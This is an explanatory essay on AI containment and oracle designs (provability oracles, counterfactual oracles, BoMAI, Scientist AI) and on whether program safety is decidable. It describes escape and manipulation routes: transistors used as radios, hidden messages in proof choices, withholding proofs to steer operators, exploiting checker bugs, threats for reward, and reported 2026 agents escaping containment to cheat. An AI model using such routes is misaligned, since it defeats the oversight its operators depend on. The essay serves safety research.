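An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all its options in mind. This differs from containment in a box, since people can lock up a machine without knowing everything it might try. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, gives superior intelligence as the classic cause. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play chess as well as it did. But a system less capable than a human can also surprise people, by searching among strategies they don't usually consider.

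In noughts and crosses, a person who knows the basic strategy plays perfectly, so even a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them.

Chess has far more possible games, about 10^120 by a well-known estimate. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky imagines chess as pure logic, in a universe of only a board and two players, with the rules of chess as its laws of physics. A human there couldn't predict Stockfish's moves and would nearly always lose. But anyone could predict that each game would end in a win, a loss or a draw, and that nothing else would happen. Logical chess meets the first condition but fails the second, so it isn't rich.

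Chess played in a room with an opponent and a referee is a rich domain. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some ways to win, such as annoying, bribing or drugging the opponent, switching the pieces while they look away, bribing the referee, or sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. The rules of chess haven't changed, but they no longer limit what a player can do, and nobody could list every way to win.

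In all these examples, people would understand the trick once they saw it. Arbital calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can use facts people don't know, so that they wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house might think of running river water through it. They wouldn't think of an air conditioner, and if they were shown a sketch of one, they wouldn't see that it would work. As *strong uncontainability* explains in its version of the example, they would first have to learn how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

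The air conditioner example makes it hard to be confident that people today know every way to achieve something, but it doesn't make every limit doubtful. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, which chemists have good reason to think no intelligence could do. By contrast, people understand human psychology poorly and have often been surprised by what works on them. So a superintelligence is more likely to find an unknown way to influence its operators than an unknown chemical reaction.

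### Every game runs on a machine

Logical noughts and crosses exists only in thought, but a real program that plays it runs on a computer in a room with people nearby. Arbital describes a hypothetical player that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. If that were possible, the player would have many more options than the nine squares. Yudkowsky therefore ranks real-world noughts and crosses as a richer domain than logical Go.

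Part of this has happened by accident. An evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a design and keeps the ones that work, was supposed to produce a clock circuit but produced one that used its transistors as a radio. That algorithm could test its circuits on real hardware, but a program that never learns what its transistors do to the outside world would have to work out how to use them as a radio without any trials.

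The reply is that some physical links are useless for control. A pebble on the Earth pulls on the Moon, but if someone lifted a 100-gram pebble by one metre and held it there for a year, the change in its pull would move the Moon by at most about 10^-22 metres, less than a millionth of the width of an atomic nucleus. To use a link, a system has to produce an effect that stands out from everything else going on and know enough about the outside to predict the response. Arbital accepts that the pebble fails this test, because nobody thinks an AI could isolate and control such an effect.

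A computer's radio emissions are a much stronger link than the pebble, but engineers can measure and shield them. The objection therefore shows that no real computer is a perfectly bounded domain, but not that every real computer is a rich one. Links that nobody has thought to measure remain a matter of judgement. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence in a sandbox with no rich output is nearer 20 per cent or 80 per cent. Yudkowsky also proposes a stricter standard, that a design should be safe even if the system were all-powerful, which no argument from weak links could meet.

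### The provability oracle

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue in which Alice keeps restricting an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, until Bob can find no way for it to do harm. She first seals it in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link to Earth. Bob points out that the radio waves depend on what the transistors do, so Alice puts the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob then objects that it could manipulate the people who read its answers, so she decides not to tell it about humans. He thinks it could still deduce a great deal from its own code, so Alice limits each answer to a few bits and fixes when it arrives.

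This still isn't enough for Bob, because Alice wants to ask the AI questions such as which of two policies would do more to make the world safe from AI. The answer is only one bit, but a hostile system could use it to steer people towards building another hostile system.

Finally, Alice proposes asking the AI only for proofs. The operators choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a short list of axioms from which almost all ordinary mathematics can be derived. The proof goes to a checking program, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt steel, then destroys the checker, so nobody reads the proof. Bob agrees that this "might actually work" but says it is "now useless".

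The checker makes this bit safer than the bit about policies. If the checker works, the AI can get a 1 only by supplying a valid proof, so it can't mislead anyone into believing a false theorem. A 0 is no evidence that the theorem is unprovable, because the AI can still withhold a proof it has found. Operators who ignore every 0 are no worse informed than they were before they asked.

Arbital treats this system as roughly the limit of what people can survey. It proposes that any superintelligence with more complicated options has, as far as humans can judge, at least a one in three chance of being cognitively uncontainable. Arbital offers this figure as a rule for caution and doesn't derive it.

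Bob calls the oracle "useless" in the sense that it wouldn't protect the world from other AIs. Alice replies that it could take mathematics further than humans would get in two hundred years. Bob grants that some fields would be decades ahead, but thinks his own field, the mathematics of safe AI, would have gained a week or a month, because its researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems to prove. If the AI suggested the theorems as well, it would again have many ways to influence them.

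I think Bob's verdict is too harsh, even by this standard. One reader of the dialogue commented that the oracle is about as powerful as a good SAT solver, a program that checks whether any combination of choices satisfies a list of conditions. Engineers could ask such a system whether a circuit with fewer than a thousand parts can do a certain job, if they can define the job exactly.

They would also want the circuit, which they could get one bit at a time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the method in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* in 2010, using proofs as the example. The operators first ask whether there is a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on until the answer is yes. Then they ask whether a proof of that length starts with 0. If so, they take 0 as the first bit, and if not, it must be 1. They settle each remaining bit the same way. A proof of a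 million bits would take about two million questions. The operators end up with the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, and the AI has no influence over which one that is.

The method fails if the AI sometimes withholds a proof. By pretending it has no proof that starts with 0, it can push the operators towards one that starts with 1, and after a million such choices it could have written much of the text itself. Christiano planned to prevent this by using a new AI for each question and destroying any that failed to answer. Readers objected that the AIs might sacrifice themselves to help later ones escape, and he added a note that the scheme doesn't work. Asking more questions makes the oracle more useful but also gives it more room to influence the operators.

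### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

Alice would ask the oracle, for example, whether the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is provable. Bob asks how knowing that would save the world. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The following day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

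Bob's point still holds, since knowing that the hypothesis is true doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. But the proof is also evidence about the system that found it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test, including making better AI. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035.

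A provability oracle could have given the same warning with a single bit. If it had output a 1, its operators would have learned, without reading any text it had written, that the system was far more capable than the forecasts implied. A 0 would not have been reassuring, because a capable system might hide its abilities.

### What a proof checker does and doesn't establish

*Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes a language designed around a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks proofs from sources nobody has to trust. The kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules, so it doesn't matter whether the prover is careless or hostile. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran all 175,187 files of the proof through the kernel and found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently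 written kernel gave the same result. People could therefore be sure of the theorem before they understood why it was true.

The kernel doesn't check that the theorem is the one people had in mind. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but lets the numbers be zero, which makes it false, since 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. People would discover that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept a valid proof of it.

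The right theorem may also be missing. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 mathematical results in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

The Riemann proof was a good case for formal verification because experts had already agreed on the statement to be proved. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports a formal statement of the hypothesis written before the proof, and experts had carefully vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge and Claude had proved exactly that statement. Experts have agreed on such statements for few questions about the safety of an AI, which limits how far formal verification of software can follow this example.

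People also have to trust the checker. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding flaws in software, including Lean's kernel. An AI might exploit such a flaw to pass off a false proof. Breitner (2026) had not seen an AI try this unless asked to, but built a new checker, described in *Riemann con leche*, with a proof that its method can never accept a false theorem. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the software that turns the checker into a running program could still have bugs.

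Claude wrote most of Breitner's checker under close human supervision, so the same company's AI helped to produce both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. This matters less because the official kernel and several third-party checkers written in different programming languages also accepted the proof, and an error would have had to get past all of them.

Finally, people can't learn from a valid proof what else the prover has done. Claude wasn't contained. It exchanged ideas with Alpöge for weeks, which resulted in a large body of code that other people downloaded. Compiling AI-written code can itself be risky, so the Xena blogger sandboxed an earlier AI-written proof before compiling it. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checkers on an exported copy that held the proof only as data, so that malicious code in the original couldn't interfere.

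A valid proof can also carry a hidden message, as Christiano warned in 2010 with the Riemann hypothesis as his example. If each of the 17 million lines involved one choice that didn't affect the proof, such as between two names for a variable, those choices could carry about two million characters of text, whereas Alice's oracle would have let out only one bit. There is no sign that this proof contains hidden text, but the checkers weren't looking for it.

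### What people give up

Alice's oracle would also have destroyed the ideas in the proof, which are what mathematicians most want from it. Rubinstein has been using the Lean code to write an explanation that humans can follow. He would have had nothing to work from if he had received only a 1 from the checker. His draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

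The losses could be much larger outside mathematics. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants as a superintelligence might serve us. In one story the humans may only give the ants information. They can say where food is but can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills many of the ants. In another the humans may act, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but aren't allowed to develop an antifungal drug, so many colonies still collapse. Conitzer assumes that these restrictions work and the humans stay obedient. The ants lose most of the benefit because they couldn't have understood the most helpful actions.

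The analogy probably overstates the loss for humans, who can learn chemistry and run clinical trials. A doctor can test whether a drug works without knowing why. But a trial shows only the effects somebody measures, so people who used a drug they didn't understand would accept some of the risk that a narrow system avoids.

In *Relevant limited AI*, Yudkowsky and alexei say that finding a task that a safely limited AI could do and that would prevent a catastrophe is an open problem. They don't think deciding that humanity should build only provability oracles would help, because somebody would eventually build something else, and the oracle gives its owners no obvious way to stop them.

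## Question-answering systems designed to have no reason to leave

Some researchers have tried to design a system that would gain nothing by escaping, even if it could, rather than use walls, guards and checking programs to stop one that might want to get out.

Most of this work concerns oracles. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways of controlling them and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

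A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains why an oracle might be safer. An oracle with no limbs or machinery can't build a factory. A safe oracle is also easier to define. Libertarians and communists would want very different things from an AI that ran the world, but both would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately, though they might still disagree about which accurate facts an answer should include.

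An oracle's answers can be dangerous because they can persuade or mislead the people who act on them. The oracle could also become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to turn it off.

The companion paper suggests checking a random sample of answers, chosen only after the oracle has given them. If 1 per cent of its answers were lies, the chance of 1,000 random checks missing them all would be about one in 23,000. But if it told a single lie in a million answers, 1,000 checks would have a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. Random checks can therefore show that an oracle rarely lies, but they are unlikely to catch a single important lie.

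According to the same paper, further work on physical barriers will probably add little because people already understand them fairly well, and work on the oracle's motives is more promising. One suggestion is to make an oracle indifferent to how its answers affect people.

### The counterfactual oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turn this suggestion into a design. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle can be arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would eventually get it released, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would give such an answer.

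The operators could switch the oracle off before anyone read its answer. It would then gain nothing from being released, but it would also have no reason to answer well. A counterfactual oracle is also switched off before anyone reads its answer, but it can earn a reward when nobody reads the answer at all. On a small, random share of occasions, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the actual outcome, and scores the answer against it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. On every other occasion, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read its answer.

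The reward rule is

R = I × S(F, o)

Here, I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity people asked about, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, which means the oracle gets the best score on average by giving its honest expectation of F. A common choice is S = −(F − o)², so larger errors lower the score more.

Suppose people ask an oracle for a company's profit next year, in millions of dollars, and one answer in 100 is erased at random. The oracle estimates that if nobody reads its answer, the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 10. If it answers 7, it will be wrong by 3 either way and score −9. If it answers 10, it will score 0 or −36, for an average of −18. Since only one answer in 100 counts, the expected rewards are −0.09 and −0.18, so 7 is the better answer.

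Suppose the answer 999 would somehow lead its readers to release the oracle. In 99 cases out of 100, they would read it after the oracle had shut down with a reward of zero. In the other case, nobody would read it, and the oracle would score about −984,000. Answering 999 would therefore only lower the oracle's expected reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies in this way. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for predictions nobody saw, but not for predictions people saw.

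That remaining error is the tradeoff for safety. An oracle scored on the predictions people saw could have predicted 10.5 for the same company and been exactly right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. It would have learned to choose predictions that come true because people see them. The counterfactual oracle has no reason to do this, so its predictions are slightly off once people read them.

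The design also restricts what people can ask. A machine has to be able to score the answer, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody will test the treatment when the answer is erased. After an erasure, the operators must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if one answer in 100 were erased, it would need about 50,000 questions to get 500 scored examples.

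A commenter in *The germ of an idea*, an online discussion of how to make an AI indifferent, argued that the more an oracle helps humanity, the less relevant it is to know what would happen if nobody could read its answers. A forecast of a million deaths in an epidemic would be a valuable warning, but a government that acted on it still wouldn't know how many people would die.

### Choosing from a short list

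The low-bandwidth oracle can only give answers from a short list that people have already judged safe. Its reward depends only on its next answer. If its reward also depended on later answers, it might spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking ones.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the list contains companies, and people want to know which one's shares will do best over the next week. The reward is

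R = (N − r) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of companies on the list and r is the rank that the chosen company turns out to have. With five companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0.5 for the third best and 0 for the worst. The message that would free it isn't on the list, so it can do no better than to pick a company.

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this oracle gets its score after people have read its answer. If investors rush to buy whatever it names, it can earn the full reward by naming the company whose share price its endorsement would raise the most. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it.

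The design can handle some questions with no obvious right answer. To find out which of several research projects is most promising, a laboratory could fund the oracle's choice and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better judges rate its choice. The oracle would have no reason to favour a project that would bring it more computing power next year, because its reward would already be settled by then. It could still gain by favouring projects that look impressive to the judges.

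Combining short answers can undo the protection. Suppose the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but they have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. If two oracles each supply half of the answer, they could together write a dangerous message that neither could write alone. The operators can prevent this only if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

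### Boxed Myopic AI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) applies a similar idea to an agent that works with a person over many exchanges. The agent, called Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1.

BoMAI works in episodes. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets zero reward for any remaining steps. It chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. That reward is fixed by the time the operator can do anything outside, so power over the outside world would be useless to BoMAI. Cohen and colleagues expect an advanced version to work out that the outside world exists, but they claim it could see exactly how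 to take over and still have no reason to do so.

At first a human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, and BoMAI learns from them. It consults the mentor less and less. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

BoMAI also has to learn where its reward comes from, and it could get this wrong. When the operator types a reward of 0.8, the computer stores 0.8 in its memory. BoMAI might conclude that its reward is either the number the operator types or the number in memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both explanations fit everything it has seen. But if BoMAI believes its reward is the number in memory, it might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change that number. It would then have a reason to influence the outside world, even though its real reward gave it none.

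Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour models that need little memory, where a model is a program that predicts observations and rewards. A model in which outside events affect the current episode's reward has to use memory to keep track of the outside world during the episode, while other models can leave this until the episode is over. BoMAI therefore gives each model a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model uses during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

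They call a model benign if its rewards don't depend on any outside event that BoMAI's actions in the same episode have caused. Their theorem can be written as

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) = 1

So the more severely BoMAI penalises memory, the closer to certain it is that BoMAI will eventually lose all interest in affecting the outside.

The theorem relies on two main assumptions. The first is that BoMAI starts by giving some probability to the true model of its environment. The second is that any harmful model that is accurate enough needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, and their case for the second assumption depends on the room being properly sealed.

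The assumption about memory is the more doubtful one. Cohen and colleagues found that programs for larger environments used more memory, among those that had scored above the median on a public set of test environments. This fits the general idea, but extending the finding to a model of a room and the planet around it is a large extrapolation.

The theorem's guarantee holds only "eventually", with no limit on how many episodes that takes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside to make elaborate plans. Nobody can test this on the full design, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The design's value is therefore theoretical. Many researchers expect almost any very capable agent to seek power as an instrumental goal, and BoMAI is an exception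 if its assumptions hold.

An agent that is indifferent to the outside world won't take care of it either. BoMAI gets its reward for convincing the operator, so being right helps it only as far as the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover a bad answer and try again. That seems too relaxed if the answer is a drug that somebody then gives to patients. Cohen and colleagues worry more that BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it got a high reward. But they argue that it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

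### When training produces a different goal

These designs all depend on the system pursuing the reward its designers chose, but training may produce a system that pursues something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that makes it behave well in training and testing but not afterwards. For instance, a program trained in mazes where the exit is always next to a green lamp may learn to look for green lamps rather than the exit.

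In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio discussed that year's incidents with AI agents in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*. Some agents had escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks, and some had worked together towards goals that nobody had specified. None of the agents was an oracle of the kinds described here, but the incidents are a reason to take the objection seriously.

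The counterfactual oracle's design gives some protection against training that instils the wrong goal. If training produced an oracle that wanted its published predictions to come true, it would predict 10.5 for the company that would have made 6. It can't tell in advance which answers will be erased, so it would eventually score badly on an erased answer, and training would correct it. But an oracle that wanted something in the outside world could answer accurately for years and then give one manipulative answer, with a 99 per cent chance that people would read it. The reward rule would not deter this oracle, because it wouldn't be seeking the reward.

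The low-bandwidth oracle is more robust because it can only choose answers from a list, whatever its goals. It could still choose the most harmful answer on that list.

BoMAI avoids the problem in theory, because its designers write the goal directly into the algorithm and it learns only its model of the world. A version that engineers could run would probably need a trained neural network, which might acquire other goals. If it did, the AI could have a reason to influence the world outside the room, and the operator might leave and do whatever it had talked them into.

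### Scientist AI

Bengio and his co-authors want to avoid giving the system goals at all. Their 2025 proposal, Scientist AI, combines a model that produces theories to explain what people have observed with a program that uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It can also make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, much like the counterfactual oracle.

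Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. A year later the group published a detailed safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In it, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) contrast their approach with earlier attempts to contain a finished superintelligence. They want to train the AI inside the box so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

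The training data for these systems separates what people have said from what is true. If someone wrote that a drug is safe, the system learns as fact only that the person wrote it, and has to estimate how likely the drug is to be safe. When it reads about people lying or begging for their lives, it should treat this as evidence about people, not as behaviour to copy.

Training is also changed so that it never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers cannot even choose between two saved versions by comparing how well they did in use. The predictor can still forecast what its answers would cause, but training does not favour one outcome over another.

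A guardrail then checks each answer before release and withholds it if answering, rather than staying silent, would raise the probability of serious harm too much. The same predictor estimates the probability of harm in both cases, so the main worry is that it might underestimate harm in order to get dangerous answers through.

The central theorem limits the chance that training will produce such a predictor:

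P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The predictors that random initial settings could produce can be grouped by their training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If, hypothetically, R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a predictor would have to underestimate harm on many related questions, in a consistent way, to bring about a complicated disaster, and hardly any would do this by accident. They expect C to be small because training never rewards it. They say the source of the errors doesn't matter, since a hidden goal and an ordinary mistake would both have to produce the same rare pattern.

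The theorem is only as reassuring as the values of C and R, and the case for those values so far rests on argument. C could be very large if the networks that predict best also tend to develop goals of their own. Nobody can yet measure C or R for a complete system, because part of the design is still a list of requirements, with no finished method for separating claims from facts.

The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, from people who misuse the predictor, or from groups of predictors that interact. It applies only to disasters that need many errors or very large ones, not to those that one modest error could cause. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the network might contain beliefs it can't express in words, which its explanations would leave out.

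A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* thinks the 2025 paper draws too sharp a line between predictors and agents. Someone could train a program only to grade chess moves, but if they then label its top-graded output a "move", the same program plays chess. The 2026 design puts decisions about what to do in separate code that people can inspect, but its safety theorem doesn't cover agents built this way.

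### If other people build agents

Like the provability oracle, the two oracles and BoMAI do nothing directly to stop somebody else from building an AI without such limits, and building them might even help them do so. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on oracles, anyone who can make a good oracle can probably make a generally capable AI.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds that if people could give an oracle completely safe goals, they could probably do the same for an AI that acts freely, and would no longer need the oracle. This objection applies less to Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs, which don't require people to specify what humans value, only to control what the oracle can say or when it gets its reward.

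Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for agents that other people build. If an agent proposed installing a software update, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm before letting it go ahead. *AI Safety* (2026) argues that this guardrail should be one part of a larger system, with independent checks on the predictions and controls on how the agent operates.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that developers could use the same mathematics to build an agent with similar guarantees. If that works, they would have less reason to build dangerous agents, because safer ones could do much of the same work.

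But a guardrail restrains only the agents whose owners use it. The 2025 paper itself warns that some people may deliberately release an AI that tries to preserve itself, because they underestimate the danger or want AI to replace humanity.

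## Whether a program's safety can be decided or proved

A guardrail estimates the danger of one action at a time. Developers would be in a stronger position if they could check a program before running it and know for certain whether it would ever do harm. In January 2021 six computer scientists published a proof that no procedure can do this for every program. The proof is correct, but how much it matters for containment depends on which program people need to check. Many popular accounts read it more broadly, to mean that nobody could make a complex AI safe.

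### The halting problem

Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 halts, and one that prints every whole number never does. For other programs, it is harder to tell. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. The program runs forever if the conjecture is true and halts if it is false, and as of November 2026 nobody had proved or disproved it.

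The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input and works out, in finite time, whether the program will halt. Running the program answers the question only if it halts, since a program that has run for a year might still halt tomorrow.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts or runs forever. Suppose there were such a procedure, H. Someone could then write a program G that applies H to G's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. (G is an ordinary program, because a program can reconstruct its own code.) G loops forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong about G either way, so it can't be right about every program.

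A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly for every case in finite time. Many individual cases may still be easy, such as a program that counts to 10.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. One example is whether a program ever prints the word "yes". Given any program M and input w, people can write a new program that runs M on w without printing anything and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when M halts on w, so a method that could always tell whether a program prints "yes" would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which a computer can check directly.

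### A proof about harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to harm. They imagine a checker, Harm(R, D), that takes a program R and its input D and always answers correctly whether running R on D would harm humans. Their proof that there can be no such checker has four steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then carries out HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.
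3. T can't hurt anyone while it runs in isolation. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when it reaches its second instruction, which happens exactly when T halts on I.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether T halts on I. Since this works for every T and I, the checker would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

HaltHarm is a contrived program. To connect it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and his co-authors assume that a superintelligence can run any program on any input, that its own input may be as complicated as the state of the world, and that it has at least one harmful operation available. Predicting its behaviour would then mean predicting arbitrary programs. They conclude that nobody can compute a perfect answer to the containment problem, and that at best people will have to accept a small but nonzero error rate.

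Alfonseca and his colleagues also grant that people already live with such errors. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't lead to a nuclear war, yet people use phones every day. The researchers doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but they say computability theory can't settle whether it would.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied the following month with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It accepts the theorem but objects to the conclusion, because engineers need to judge only the program they have written, not every possible program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem.

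The reply also challenges the added assumption. Developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary. Even a system that could run any program would presumably choose ones likely to finish and be useful. A person with pencil, paper and enough patience can also carry out any program by hand, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

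Alfonseca and his co-authors had already answered part of this in their paper. They argue that formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a particular program meets a stated specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used to schedule trains. But a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language, have powerful sensors and take in the state of the world, because people would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

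The point about the language is weak, because engineers have verified large programs written in C, which is as general as any language. The point about the world is better, because to prove that a program acting on the whole world never harms anyone, engineers would need an exact definition of harm and a reliable model of how the world responds, and they have neither. But this difficulty has little to do with the halting problem, since it would remain even if every program were certain to halt. CSER concedes that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk. The practical difficulty therefore remains, and the exchange refutes only the claim that mathematics rules out a solution.

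### What a gatekeeper can confirm

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) identifies more exactly where checking fails. In its setup, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper may use any rulebook, as long as a machine can check the evidence for each verdict in finite time. The results differ for three simple rules.

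| Rule for the program | Can the gatekeeper confirm every violation? | Can the gatekeeper confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The gatekeeper can find out that a program opens the safe by running it for long enough. But if the safe is still shut after a million steps, the program might open it on the next one. Sometimes the gatekeeper can tell from the code that a program will never open the safe, for example when it contains no instruction for doing so, but no set of such rules identifies every program that leaves the safe shut.

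The rule about secrets is close to Lampson's worry about leaks and harder to check, even though Pérez-Acle ignores covert timing channels. The gatekeeper can run the program once with each secret and compare the reports. Reports that agree so far may still differ later. If one run has published less than the other, that run may have stopped, which would reveal the secret, or it may just be slow.

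The Goldbach program looks ordinary but is hard to prove safe. It searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one, so it is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18, and the program passed every test Pérez-Acle gave it, up to a million steps. A similar program for the Riemann hypothesis would have been equally hard to certify until November 2026, when the Lean proof showed that it would never open the safe.

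However long a rulebook is, if it never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle can construct a safe program that it fails to certify. This program searches for evidence that the rulebook certifies it as safe, and does something unsafe if it finds any. Certifying the program would therefore be a mistake. Since the rulebook never makes that mistake, the search never succeeds and the program stays safe. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence.

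Real computers have limited time and memory, which makes a program's safety decidable in principle, but the check can take extremely long. With a limit of T steps, a gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox for T steps and observe what it does. No gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster on every program, because a program can apply the gatekeeper's method to its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict. Any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to do this within T steps will be wrong. If memory is limited instead, a program with m bits can be in 2^m different states, and in the worst case an always-correct checker needs about that many steps. For 300 bits, less than the memory needed for 40 typed characters, that is about 10^90 steps.

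Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, between 4 and 24 instructions long, to see how often ordinary programs cause trouble. Only 1.6 per cent of them broke the rule about the safe. Among the longest programs, 8-step tests missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, 16-step tests missed 2.9 per cent, and 32-step tests missed 0.2 per cent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Longer tests didn't eliminate the errors on the rule about secrets, because a few harmless programs published the same endless sequence at different speeds and never looked identical at any one moment.

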